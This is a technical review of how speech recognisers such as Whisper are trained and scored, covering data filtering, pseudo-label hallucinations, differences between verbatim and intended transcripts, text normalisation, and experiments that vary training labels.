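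In *OWSM v4*, Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025) found that how strictly data should be filtered depends on the language. They cleaned YODAS, 370,000 hours of YouTube audio in 149 languages, to train an open family of models in the style of Whisper. They used an existing model to realign the text with the audio and score how well the two matched in each short utterance. After a language check, 284,000 hours in 75 languages remained. They then grouped the utterances into longer stretches of up to 30 seconds and discarded a stretch if any utterance in it scored among the lowest for its language.

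Setting this limit at the lowest 10% removed 41% of the audio, because one bad utterance removes the whole stretch, including several good utterances. If a typical stretch had five utterances and the low scores were spread evenly, the chance that all five pass would be $0.9^5$, or 59%, which is consistent with the 41% removed. At 30% the same calculation gives 17%, close to the 15% that remained.

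To choose a limit, the researchers trained an existing model further on each version and tested it on Common Voice, a collection of short recordings by volunteers. The table shows the WER for four of the eleven languages.

| Lowest scores removed | Hours left | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283,600 | over 100% | over 100% | 65.5% | over 100% |
| 10% | 166,400 | 36.4% | 54.6% | 18.5% | 15.7% |
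| 30% | 43,000 | 31.9% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 17.6% |

Without the score filter, the model often got stuck repeating a few tokens, and its WER exceeded 100% in nine of the eleven languages. Yet on long English presentations the same model had a WER of 5.0%, compared with 4.3% after filtering at 10%. A developer who tested it only on presentations would hardly have noticed the damage. The stricter limit of 30% improved results for Indonesian and Vietnamese but worsened them for Russian and Spanish. Peng and colleagues chose 10% as a compromise.

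Filtering helps less when the data is already good. In *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) filtered an earlier training set drawn from 25 public collections, restored its punctuation and capitals, and reported better performance with 15% less data. A year later, Peng and colleagues, including Tian, described the gain from that filtering as "marginal and inconsistent" and attributed this to the generally good quality of the original data. Ngo and colleagues tested the small models from before and after that change on seven English collections, and the average WER was 7.3% before and 7.4% after.

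Cleaned web data can still add variety that existing collections lack. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trained models on increasing amounts of speech and found that transcription of Korean, Polish and Dutch had almost stopped improving by 180,000 hours. Adding another 180,000 hours from YODAS improved it considerably in all three languages. *OWLS* describes the added data as high quality but includes no model trained on an uncleaned version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cleaning from that of new kinds of recording.

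### Where recognisers are weak

Filtering data by comparing it with a machine transcript favours speech that machines already transcribe well. In the Japanese experiments this affected noisy recordings, but it can also affect whole languages. *WorldSpeech* (2026), which matches existing transcripts to recordings in many languages, reports that the amount of usable speech drops sharply when the first recogniser is weak in the language. Even when the transcripts are good, the program can't match them to the recordings. The loss is therefore greatest in languages that have little training data to begin with.

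For languages with little data, reading the transcripts is more practical. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) describes adapting an NVIDIA recogniser to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. The problems included inconsistent spelling, missing audio files, and annotation markers and non-speech events transcribed as words. These markers are artifacts, like subtitle credits, although they come from annotators' working habits. Gatere sometimes deleted a faulty transcript instead of repairing it, because a wrong repair would become a training label.

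Gatere also reports that the system produced too much text for short utterances. The main Kalenjin result, a WER of 68.74%, comes from 2,411 recordings whose reference transcripts have at least three tokens and no annotation markers or digits. This filtering makes the score easier to interpret, but leaves out many of the short utterances where extra text would matter most.

### What a lower error rate leaves out

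The larger projects judged their filters in a similar way. Ngo and colleagues measured WER on 21 collections of speech, and Matsuura and Mimura measured CER on three. Such tests can reveal hallucinations that occur during speech, such as the loops that pushed the WER above 100% on Common Voice, but not what a model writes when nobody is speaking.

A model that transcribes speech accurately can still often write words over non-speech sounds. Zolkepli tested five models on both non-speech sounds and LibriSpeech's audiobook readings. Large-v3, turbo and the Malay version of large-v2 all had a WER of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, but they wrote words over non-speech sounds at rates ranging from 76.0% to 89.9%. The Malay version of turbo did so far less often than the other four, but had the worst WER, at 10.6%.

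The fall from 37.2% to 20.7% in the OLMoASR experiments is therefore good evidence that the model transcribes speech better. It may also hallucinate less, especially if the filter removed many texts with no matching speech. But the filter could equally have removed correct blank labels, which would make hallucination more likely. Comparing how the models trained on unfiltered and filtered data transcribe recordings of noise would show whether filtering reduced hallucination.

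### Filters for pseudo-labels

Developers who train on another model's transcripts also need to filter them. The teacher model, which writes the pseudo-labels, may invent text, and the student model would otherwise learn those inventions as correct. Distil-Whisper's developers, whom Zolkepli quotes, used "a simple word error rate heuristic" to keep only the best of Whisper's transcripts. Kotoba-Whisper's developers used the same method for Japanese.

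In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate process for NVIDIA's corpus. They started with 1.06 million hours of audio from three open collections. Much of it came from YouTube with subtitles, which they considered unreliable, so they transcribed the audio again with Whisper large-v3. A separate program first picked out the stretches with speech, which reduced hallucinations. They then discarded transcripts with repeated phrases, implausibly long words or entries from a list of phrases that Whisper often invents. After these and other filters, 643,000 hours (60.7%) remained.

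The list of phrases includes "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a Canadian broadcaster's subtitle credit, and "Thank you very much". Filtering out the French credit is safe because hardly anyone says it aloud. But people do say "Thank you very much", and the phrase occurs twice in a parliamentary debate that Koluguri and colleagues use as an example of a good transcript. Their filter presumably requires more than a partial match, since it would otherwise have removed that example. It could still remove a segment in which the chair says only "Thank you very much".

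Koluguri and colleagues also removed transcripts with an unusually low or high number of characters per second. This can catch credits in any language without a list. The Amara credit has 36 characters, so over 30 seconds of music its rate is 1.2 characters per second, while ordinary English speech has roughly 15. But if the segment covers only the 2.5 seconds the credit is on screen, the rate is about 14, which is similar to normal speech.

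Koluguri and colleagues then had a language model correct the punctuation and capitals in the surviving labels, so a student model trained on this text learns from the output of both Whisper and the language model. The researchers accepted the edited version if it differed from Whisper's by no more than 5% of characters. This limit allows the language model to correct typing errors but also to make small changes of wording, and the researchers say the quality of such changes needs further testing.

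To test the corpus, the researchers trained one model on 14,000 hours of its English parliamentary speech and another on 23,500 hours from an earlier set of Whisper transcripts. The average WER on a standard group of English tests was 12.57% for the smaller set and 12.68% for the larger one, so the smaller set gave similar accuracy with about 40% less data. But the researchers had retranscribed the audio as well as filtering it, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the hallucination filter alone. They also didn't test either model on audio without speech.

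### Does the student inherit the fault?

Zolkepli argues that filtering pseudo-labels removes the teacher's errors from the training data but doesn't prevent the student from making them. When Whisper transcribes music as "Thanks for watching", a good filter deletes the clip, so the student can't learn from it that the correct transcript is empty. Most speech collections already contain few such clips, because their developers cut the recordings to the parts where somebody speaks. According to Zolkepli, the student then learns the teacher's behaviour on clear speech and inherits its tendency to produce text for all other audio.

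To show how much the cutting hides, he ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections. He counted failures using the same two signs he had used to choose his real recordings: words where a detector found no speech, and long loops of a single token.

| Collection | Content | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings, recorded with distant microphones | 2.94% |
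| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Conference calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio with noisy transcripts | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speech | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, "clean" part | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

AudioSet's rate is 133 times GigaSpeech's, although both contain YouTube audio. Zolkepli attributes the gap to GigaSpeech having been cut to speech. This is partly true by definition, since one of his two signs of failure requires a clip without detectable speech, and such clips are rare after cutting. The two collections also contain different recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting. Still, the figures support the narrower claim that a collection like GigaSpeech would give a student model very few of the clips on which Whisper fails.

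Zolkepli argues that the student then fails in the same way, but he doesn't test this. His benchmark doesn't include Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper or the NVIDIA models trained on Granary, and he didn't compare students trained with and without a filter.

The argument is stronger for a student built from the teacher's own weights, because it starts with whatever the teacher has learned about silence, and removing bad labels may not be enough to change that. A network trained from scratch learns only from its training data. If the filter has removed every copy of the Radio-Canada credit, the student can't have learned that credit from the teacher. It may still write something over silence, because training without silent clips doesn't determine its output there, but it could just as well write nothing. Either way, its behaviour over silence reflects a gap in its training, so it is misleading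 to say that the student inherits that behaviour from the teacher.

The comparison between large-v2 and large-v3 is the closest Zolkepli's own results come to a test of inheritance, because large-v2 labelled most of large-v3's training audio. Both models transcribed most of the non-speech sounds as words, which is consistent with large-v3 inheriting this behaviour from large-v2. But large-v3 was also trained on weakly labelled audio, so it could have learned this behaviour directly from subtitles.

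A proper test would train the same network from scratch three times on the same recordings: with all of the teacher's transcripts, with only the filtered ones, and with the filtered ones plus the discarded non-speech clips, labelled as empty. If the second network still produced the teacher's stock phrases over noise, some of those phrases must have passed the filter. If it produced other text and the third produced none, the lack of empty examples would be the more likely cause. Testing NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 wouldn't answer the question, because its developers trained it on Granary but also added non-speech audio to reduce hallucinations.

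## Comparing different transcripts of the same speech

A word error rate depends on who typed the reference transcript. If another careful transcriber would have typed something different, part of the measured error comes from the choice of reference and would remain even if the recogniser identified every spoken word. Researchers can estimate that part by collecting several transcripts of the same recording and scoring them against each other.

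### Is there one right transcript?

Anyone who writes speech down has to leave most of it out, so they always have to decide what is worth keeping. A phonetician can make a narrow transcript, which records fine details of pronunciation, or a broad one, which omits them. Conversation analysts study pauses and intonation, which ordinary transcripts leave out. Even a transcript that includes every "um" doesn't record the speaker's tone and speed.

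Cleaning up speech in a transcript can change how a speaker comes across. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) quote the linguist Mary Bucholtz on transcribers who might think they do a speaker a favour by "cleaning up" the speech. If somebody says "I seen it" and the transcript has "I saw it", the reader learns the same facts but can't tell that the speaker used a dialect form, which is what a linguist studying that dialect would be interested in.

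Heuser and colleagues define transcription style as the choices a transcriber makes when there are several reasonable ways to write something. This excludes typing errors and misheard words. The definition doesn't specify which ways are reasonable, and they acknowledge that people disagree about that.

People usually disagree less about which transcript is right once somebody says what it is for. *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech* (Romana, Koishida and Provost, 2023) gives the example "and uh we were I was fortunate", which becomes "and I was fortunate" in an intended transcript. Somebody dictating a letter wants the short version, but a clinician who counts hesitations needs the long one. In earlier work with Parkinson's patients, Romana found that hesitations and repetitions could help predict scores on a test for cognitive impairment, but the speech recogniser deleted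 many of them, which limited their use. The tidy transcript is wrong for that purpose, even though the patient said every word in it. It could also matter in a police interview that a witness began with "we were" before changing to "I was".

Some transcripts are better than others, even though every transcript selects what to record. One that drops a "not" or adds the Amara subtitle credit is wrong for any ordinary purpose.

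Subtitles must also be short enough for viewers to read in time. Suppose a broadcaster allows three words per second and a presenter says 12 words in three seconds. Only nine words fit, so the subtitler has to cut three, and even a good subtitle will have a WER of at least 25% against a verbatim reference. Subtitlers also rephrase. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) lists condensed phrasing and changes of tense among the editorial conventions of broadcast subtitles. Deleting hesitations from the spoken words would not produce such a text, so it falls somewhere between a tidied transcript and a translation.

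### How far human transcribers differ

Heuser and colleagues took about 10 hours of interviews from a public collection of African American English, which already had transcripts by linguists. They ordered three more verbatim transcripts from professional services: two from Rev, one of them with a note about the speakers' accent, and one from Amberscript. Even so, the word error rate (WER) between pairs of human transcripts ranged from about 10% to 20%. The two Rev transcripts were the most alike, and the linguists' and Amberscript's differed most.

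A program then counted how many of the differences fitted each of three explanations. Fillers, restarts and repetitions accounted for the largest share, although every service had promised a verbatim transcript. Grammatical features of African American English came second, while contractions and forms like "gonna" explained very little. Rev's style guide may have contributed to the grammatical differences, because it tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", and they can't easily do both when a speaker says "I seen it".

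Transcription services also commonly split a long recording among several transcribers, so a single human transcript can change conventions partway through. A model trained on that transcript would learn from the inconsistency.

The researchers ran two recognisers, Whisper large-v2 and Rev's own, on the same interviews. The recognisers' error rates changed by 5% depending on which human transcript served as the reference. Rev's recogniser agreed best with Rev's transcribers, whose work it was trained on, as expected of a model that learns its labellers' conventions. This suggests that part of a recogniser's accuracy comes from sharing a style guide with the transcribers. Five of the seven researchers work for Rev, but the result does not especially favour the company.

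Differences of this size occur in more than one dialect. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) compares three transcribers and finds WERs of 7.8% to 9.5% between them. Ignoring capital letters, which German uses for every noun, reduces these figures by only 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Two of the transcribers agreed about hesitations far more often than they disagreed, and both wrote "äh" at the same place 675 times.

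For English, the best-known figures come from CallHome, a collection of recorded telephone calls between friends and family. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) reports a WER of 11.3% for professional transcribers, who worked as they would on any other job, without special instructions. Before calculating this figure, the researchers removed systematic differences between these transcripts and the official reference, partly by trial and error, which they admitted amounted to "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf.

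*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports a human error rate of 6.8% on the same calls. Its transcribers first studied the guidelines behind the official reference, listened to each recording several times and had a senior colleague check their work. The best of them left out far fewer words than the transcribers in the other study, which accounts for most of the gap. Some of the 40% reduction must come from the extra listening, but some presumably comes from knowing which words the reference would include rather than from hearing the speech better.

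*Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study in which even very careful transcribers disagreed, and 95% of their disagreements were "judgment calls" involving contractions, disfluencies, and rapid or difficult speech. Disagreements about rapid or difficult speech depend partly on what each transcriber heard, so not all of the 95% were about style.

McGuire (2025) notes in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* that a conversation has no correct text other than what a person wrote down, so scoring human transcribers against a human reference is somewhat circular. Read speech is easier to score because the text existed before anyone spoke.

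Recognisers are now close enough to human transcribers for differences between human transcripts to affect comparisons. When OpenAI sent 25 recordings to four purely human transcription services, their combined error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) describes a similar check on American radio. Two people independently transcribed 100 clips and disagreed with each other only modestly less than the recogniser disagreed with a human. When the gap is this small, a further drop in WER may mean that a model recognises speech more accurately, or that its output has moved closer to one transcriber's habits.

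### One sentence, two references

*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* proposes a way to separate the two. It defines the content loss rate as the share of words in the intended transcript that are missing from the output. The rest of the WER counts as style:

$$\text{style}=\mathrm{WER}-\text{content loss rate}.$$

The verbatim transcript "and uh we were I was fortunate" has seven words, while the intended version, "and I was fortunate", has four. The table shows scores for four possible outputs.

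| Output | WER, verbatim reference | WER, intended reference | Content loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| and uh we were I was fortunate | 0% | 3/4 = 75% | 0% |
| and I was fortunate | 3/7 = 43% | 0% | 0% |
| and we were I was fortune | 2/7 = 29% | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| and I was fortunate thanks for watching | 6/7 = 86% | 3/4 = 75% | 0% |

In "and we were I was fortune", the recogniser has misheard "fortunate" and dropped the "uh". Against the intended reference, the misheard word accounts for 25 points of the 75% WER, and the leftover "we were" for the other 50. Against the verbatim reference, the formula gives 25 points of content and only 4 of style, although one of the two errors is the missing "uh", because the WER divides errors by seven words and the content loss divides them by four. In a long recording with few hesitations, the two lengths are similar and the problem is small.

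Three of the outputs have the same WER of 75% against the intended reference, though one is a perfect record of the speech and another ends with a sign-off that was never spoken. The formula doesn't distinguish these two either, because the output with the sign-off is missing no content words, so all 75 points count as style. When a recogniser hallucinates text, the style figure therefore includes that text as well as differences of convention.

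### The split on two benchmarks

The researchers applied this method to two collections that many benchmarks use, TED-LIUM (TED talks) and AMI (recorded meetings). They made a verbatim and an intended transcript of each, with the same content words in both.

| | TED-LIUM | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| WER between the two references | 3.7% | 12.1% |
| Whisper's WER | 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on the reference | not given as a single figure |
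| Whisper's content loss | 3.8% | not given as a single figure |
| Style as a share of Whisper's WER | 33% or 48% | about 60% |

The content loss on TED-LIUM is the same for both references because the formula always uses the words of the intended transcript, but switching references changes the WER of identical output by 1.6 points. The gap between Whisper large-v3 and the leader of the Open ASR Leaderboard in October 2025 was 1.8 points. That ranking averages several collections and deletes fillers before scoring, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable, but a gap of this size could be partly due to transcription style.

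The WER between the references also limits how much the choice can matter. If $d$ is the smallest number of word edits that turns one text into another, then for any output $H$, verbatim reference $V$ and intended reference $U$,

$$|d(H,V)-d(H,U)|\le d(V,U).$$

Switching from one reference transcript to another can change a system's error count by at most the number of edits separating the two references, because the output can always be turned into one reference by first turning it into the other. This limits the change in score to roughly 4 points on TED-LIUM and 12 on AMI. The limits are approximate because the two references differ in length. The choice of reference can therefore affect scores far more on conversational recordings, such as AMI's, than on prepared talks, such as TED-LIUM's.

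The 60% for AMI needs some caution because it includes any words that Whisper hallucinated and, in a meeting, would also include words that a microphone picked up from somebody else. GPT-4o generated the intended transcripts of AMI, and presumably those of TED-LIUM, so the claim that both versions contain the same content holds only if it deleted nothing but hesitations. Collapsing a false start requires judging which words the speaker meant to take back, and an error would be counted as a difference of style. GPT-4o is therefore a labelling process, and a recogniser that scores well against its transcripts has partly learned to tidy speech as GPT-4o does.

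The official references of the two collections follow different conventions. TED-LIUM's transcripts keep repetitions but omit fillers and broken-off words, while AMI's keep all three. A recogniser with one consistent style will therefore be penalised on at least one of the collections.

### When the ranking turns over

Changing the reference transcript can also reverse the systems' ranking. The same paper tests five existing recognisers on DisfluencySpeech, which has both kinds of transcript for a collection of English sentences with hesitations.

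| Recogniser | WER, verbatim reference | WER, intended reference |
|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | 4.9% | 21.1% |
| Reverb | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| CrisperWhisper | 6.4% | 20.5% |
| Canary-1B | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Whisper-medium | 10.9% | 14.2% |

Of the five recognisers in the table, AssemblyAI's model is the best against the verbatim reference and the worst against the intended one. Whisper is last against the verbatim reference and second against the intended one. Reverb does well against both, possibly because it has a setting for how verbatim its output should be. The other four rank in exactly the opposite order when the reference changes, so which recogniser is the most accurate depends on which transcript the user wants.

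The effect is stronger in German, where Whisper's WER was 24.7% against the verbatim reference and 5.7% against the intended one. The German test has only 202 sentences, which the researchers recorded with deliberate hesitations, so the gap would probably be smaller in real German conversation.

Most of Whisper's errors against the intended English reference are inserted words, which account for 10.1 of the 14.2 points. Substituted words account for 2.6 points and missing words for 1.4. A developer who saw only the total might try to make the model recognize words more accurately, which could lower the total by at most 4 points.

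### Subtitles and the Swiss German benchmark

Swiss German makes the problem harder because it has no standard spelling. Swiss television subtitles it in Standard German, so the subtitler has to translate as well as transcribe. Akeret fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 1,367 hours of such material, mainly subtitled public television, along with parliamentary debates and YouTube videos. On a public collection of 5,750 utterances that he had kept out of training, the WER fell from 28.6% to 25.6%.

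The collectors showed speakers a sentence in Standard German, asked them to say it in their dialect, and used the original sentence as the reference. The test references are therefore not verbatim transcripts, and the recogniser has to recover a sentence that the speaker had already translated. If the prompt had "machte" ("did"), the speaker will normally use the perfect tense, and Whisper may reasonably write "hat gemacht". This counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion, even though the meaning is the same.

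To estimate the cost of such differences, Akeret wrote a rule-based program that sorts each output by whether its meaning is right.

| Output | Utterances | Contribution to WER |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference or nearly so | 1,493 | 0.8 points |
| Right content, different wording | 2,211 | 10.7 points |
| Partly wrong | 1,805 | 11.8 points |
| Wrong | 241 | 2.2 points |

By his estimate, real mistakes account for 13.8 points of the WER and valid differences of wording for 11.3, or 44% of the total. (Both figures are slightly lower than the sums of the rows.) He then checked 60 outputs by hand and found that the program had overcounted mistakes. About 40% of the outputs it labelled partly wrong and 31% of those it labelled wrong were only worded differently. Correcting for this gives a real error rate of 8.5%.

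I̶t̶ would be unwise to lean on that last figure.

Sixty outputs spread over several categories are a small sample, and the correction only moves outputs from error to style. Any real mistakes among the 2,211 outputs with "right content" would raise the figure again. But a partly wrong output often also contains harmless rewording, and the 13.8 points include all of it as error. The split suggests that about half of the measured error, possibly more, comes from convention.

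Akeret also trained Whisper on the test set itself, which cut its WER on 200 of the utterances from 25.7% to 13.9%. He concludes that the benchmark mainly rewards matching its conventions, but the model could also have improved by memorising the test transcripts, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. He contrasts the 11.8-point gain with a gain of only 0.08 points from training on 1,367 hours of Swiss German. The smaller figure is the difference between the original model's WER on the 200 utterances and the trained model's WER on all 5,750, a harder set. On the full set, training on Swiss German cut WER by 3 points.

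Some of the subtitles also included text that nobody spoke. When Akeret added training sources one at a time, 14 television series from a streaming platform raised the WER from 26.0% to 28.9%. He found credit lines and sound descriptions in their subtitles and attributes the increase to them. Later, adding 125 films from the same platform, with cleaner subtitles, lowered the WER from 27.6% to 25.3%. The films also had more dialect, and each result comes from one training run and 200 test utterances, so the subtitles may not fully explain the difference.

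### Stuttered speech

The choice between verbatim and intended transcripts affects how people who stutter appear in writing. In *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips, 2,079 of them with stuttering. Sridhar transcribed every clip twice. The verbatim version keeps repeated words and interjections, as in "when when are you guys getting", and the semantic version, their term for an intended transcript, leaves them out.

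| Model | Fluent clips | Stuttered, verbatim reference | Stuttered, semantic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 23.4% | 43.5% | 48.9% |
| large-v3 | 23.0% | 41.4% | 42.0% |

Whisper makes nearly twice as many errors on stuttered speech whichever reference the evaluator uses, so most of this gap can't be a matter of convention. (Even the fluent clips have a high WER, probably because three seconds give the model very little context.)

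Large-v3 improved on large-v2 by 6.9 points against the semantic reference but by only 2.1 against the verbatim one. For one clip, large-v2 wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and large-v3 wrote "so just". Large-v3 did better on every type of stuttering against both references, except that it got worse at transcribing repeated words verbatim. It also hallucinated on 2.9% of stuttered clips, compared with 14% for large-v2. Invented words count as errors against either reference, so fewer hallucinations should have lowered both error rates. The small verbatim gain suggests that omitting repetitions cancelled part of this benefit.

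One possible reason is that large-v2 labelled most of large-v3's training audio. Suppose 60% of human captioners drop a repeated word and 40% keep it. A recogniser that always writes the most likely version will drop it every time, so a model trained on its transcripts gets no examples of the word being kept. The study doesn't test this explanation. It also ran large-v2 through OpenAI's online service and large-v3 through other software, which may have affected the results.

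Sridhar and Wu consider the loss of repetitions a step backwards, because a verbatim transcript gives people who stutter a say in how others see their speech and helps therapists study it. But Romana and colleagues cite research in which people who stutter preferred to see only their intended words when they used voice assistants and dictation. These views are compatible, because the same person may well want a verbatim transcript of a podcast and only the intended words in a text message.

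### Normalising the text before scoring

OpenAI's text normaliser removes some differences in convention before scoring. For English, it deletes anything in brackets, removes "uh", "um" and similar sounds, expands contractions, converts spelled-out numbers to digits and changes British spellings to American ones. After these steps, "you're" matches "you are", and "sixty-eight million dollars" matches "$68 million".

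OpenAI's normaliser helped Whisper noticeably more than an independent normaliser from the FairSpeech project did on three speech collections. Two of them, CallHome and Switchboard, consist of telephone calls whose reference transcripts have many contractions. The third is a set of newspaper readings with many numbers and sums of money.

Each of the normaliser's rules is reasonable by itself, since writing "you are" for "you're" isn't a mishearing. But the choice of rules is biased, because the developers wrote them for differences they noticed were raising Whisper's error rate. Harmless differences in another recogniser's output may still count as errors because nobody looked for them.

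Normalisation doesn't remove repetitions or false starts such as "we were", and it can't turn "hat gemacht" into "machte" either.

Some normalisation rules hide errors. Whisper sometimes describes sounds that didn't occur, as in the Mandarin video where it labelled a cough as a closing door. If such a description is in square brackets, the normaliser deletes it, so the error doesn't raise the WER. The normaliser also deletes "um", so a clinician can't use normalised WER to compare how well recognisers transcribe it.

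For other languages, OpenAI used a much simpler procedure, and its researchers said they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write a proper one for each. The program replaces every punctuation mark, symbol and "mark" with a space. In Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character, marks include accents added to letters, but also most of the vowel signs in Hindi and many other South Asian scripts. The correct Hindi for "Ram's book" is "राम की किताब". If a recogniser writes "राम का किताब", with the wrong grammatical gender, it has made one error in three words. After normalisation, both phrases become "र म क क त ब", six bare consonants, and the WER is zero.

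The procedure also removes Thai tone marks, so a transcript with the wrong tones can get a perfect score. Error rates for these languages are therefore lower than a reader of the transcripts would expect, and an evaluator who keeps the marks will get higher rates from the same output.

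## Training experiments that change the labels

If a recogniser copies its labelling process, changing the labels should change its output. A direct test is to train the same network several times with the same audio and settings, varying only the transcripts. Any difference in output must then come from the transcripts or from chance variation between runs. Comparing Whisper with NVIDIA's Canary can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two also differ in architecture, audio and training time. OLMoASR's filtering experiments come closer, but removing a bad transcript also removes its recording, so the audio changes too.

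Experiments that change the training labels are rare. Most start from a trained Whisper model because training one from scratch costs far more. They therefore show how new labels change a trained model, but provide only indirect evidence of how the original came to behave as it does.

### Ten thousand wrong transcripts

In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) trained five copies of a small network from scratch. They trained one on 360 hours of audiobook readings from LibriSpeech, and the other four on the same data plus 10,000 mislabelled recordings, about 34 hours. Those four differ only in how the researchers paired recordings with wrong transcripts.

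| Added recordings | Transcripts attached to them | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.4% |
| The same few, repeated | All different | 12.2% |
| All different | All different | 13.9% |
| Ten recordings, repeated | One fixed wrong transcript each | 15.4% |
| All different | The same few, repeated | 27.4% |

The mislabelling in the last row resembles subtitle credits, where the same text accompanies many recordings. The model trained on this data wrote fluent text unrelated to the speech for 8% of the test recordings, compared with 1% to 2% for the other models trained on mislabelled data. Frieske and Shi looked up the closest training sentences for each invented transcript and found that most of this model's inventions were copies of the repeated text.

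The effect is surprisingly large given that the wrong transcripts made up less than 9% of the training set. Part of the explanation may be that a correct transcript has to get every word right. Suppose the network gives each correct word of a 20-word sentence a probability of 75%. The whole sentence then has a probability of $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. If ten sentences account for all the wrong transcripts (the paper doesn't give the number), each has a probability of about 0.9% for any recording, and a decoder that looks for the most probable whole transcript would choose one of them. This should happen less often on clear recordings, where the network gives each correct word a higher probability. Consistent with this, the WER rose by 9 points on LibriSpeech's clear recordings and by 23 on the difficult ones.

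Wrong transcripts that never repeat had a subtler effect. The model trained on them scored only 2.5 points worse than the baseline, but unlike the baseline, it invented more text when the researchers put a second of loud noise before each recording. Apart from an occasional name or term, it didn't copy this text from its training data. The violent sentences that Koenecke and colleagues found in transcripts of AphasiaBank interviews match no known artifact either. Scattered mismatches in Whisper's training data are one possible source.

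All the added recordings contain speech, so the experiment doesn't reveal what these models would write over music or silence.

### Mixing two transcription conventions

*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* varied the share of verbatim transcripts in a training set from 0% to 100%, with intended transcripts making up the rest. It trained Whisper-medium for one pass over each mix, once with mode tags and once without, then tested how well each model transcribed disfluencies such as fillers, repetitions and broken-off words.

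Their measure is the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision $P$ is the share of the disfluencies in the output that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the speaker's disfluencies that the output contains:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a speaker hesitates ten times and the transcript has eight hesitations, six of them in the right places, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. A model that transcribes no disfluencies has an F1 of zero.

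Without tags, the model trained on 10% verbatim transcripts scored only 2%, meaning it almost never wrote a disfluency. Greedy decoding would have this effect, since it picks the most probable output at each step, which would nearly always be the more common version. Between 15% and 85%, the models wrote some disfluencies and left out others, and the user had no way to choose.

The width of that range suggests that the models also used clues about which convention applied. Without such clues, the probability of a clearly audible "uh" would be close to the share of verbatim transcripts, so a greedy decoder would omit nearly every "uh" when that share was below 50% and write nearly every one when it was above. When only 20% of transcripts are verbatim, the decoder can write an "uh" only if something, such as the sound of a meeting room or an earlier filler in the same transcript, makes a verbatim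 transcript much more likely than usual.

With mode tags, F1 stayed near 80% across the mixes, even when only 10% of the transcripts were verbatim. (A mix with no verbatim transcripts must be an exception, since the verbatim tags would have no examples.) So 10% was enough to teach the verbatim convention, and the untagged model's problem was that it had no signal for when to apply it. The German results followed the same pattern, although all the verbatim training transcripts were in English.

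### How the tags work

The researchers gave each convention five tags, placed before the decoder's usual tokens. They say several tags give a stronger signal than one. During training, a program picked a convention at random for each recording, inserted its tags and used the matching transcript as the target. The target for a recording of "I, uh, I want it" was therefore sometimes the full text and sometimes "I want it", and only the tags indicated which.

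Real collections complicate this scheme because annotators don't all record the same things. One collection might mark every "uh" but ignore laughter, while another does the reverse. If both carried the same verbatim tags, the network would have to write laughter in one recording and omit it in the next, with nothing to explain the difference. The researchers therefore reserved three of the verbatim tags for disfluencies and two for sounds such as laughter and coughs. A collection that marks only disfluencies gets only the disfluency tags. For examples of the sounds, they inserted recorded coughs, laughs and similar sounds into pauses in 30,000 clean recordings and gave these recordings only the sound tags.

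A missing label is evidence that nothing happened only if the annotators were listening for that kind of event. Subtitles are ambiguous in the same way, since a gap may mean that nobody spoke or that the subtitler skipped a remark.

The tags also seem to make the decoder's candidate transcripts more alike. The researchers had each model produce ten candidates per recording and measured the CER between the two most different ones, a quantity they call beam divergence. The table gives the typical value for each model.

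| Model | Meetings with disfluencies | Clear read speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| Canary-1B | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Tagged model, intended mode | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Tagged model, verbatim mode | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The tags alone may not explain the improvement on meetings. The recordings come from AMI, and the researchers had trained the tagged model on other AMI meetings, so it had an advantage in subject matter and sound. The table lacks the right comparison, a model with the same training but no tags. Familiarity can't explain why the verbatim mode is steadier than the intended mode of the same model. One likely reason is that writing down every word requires less judgment than working out which words the speaker meant to keep.

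### What a frozen Whisper can already do

The researchers also tested whether Whisper had to learn to transcribe disfluencies or could already do it. In the first stage of training, they adjusted only the new tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, and left Whisper-medium's 764 million existing parameters unchanged. In the second stage, they also trained the decoder. They report 27 new embeddings, but the tokens they list add up to 26: ten mode tags, twelve sounds, two fillers and two markers for a separate task.

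| Model | Disfluency F1, English | Disfluency F1, German | WER, intended English reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 12.0% | 10.3% | 14.2% |
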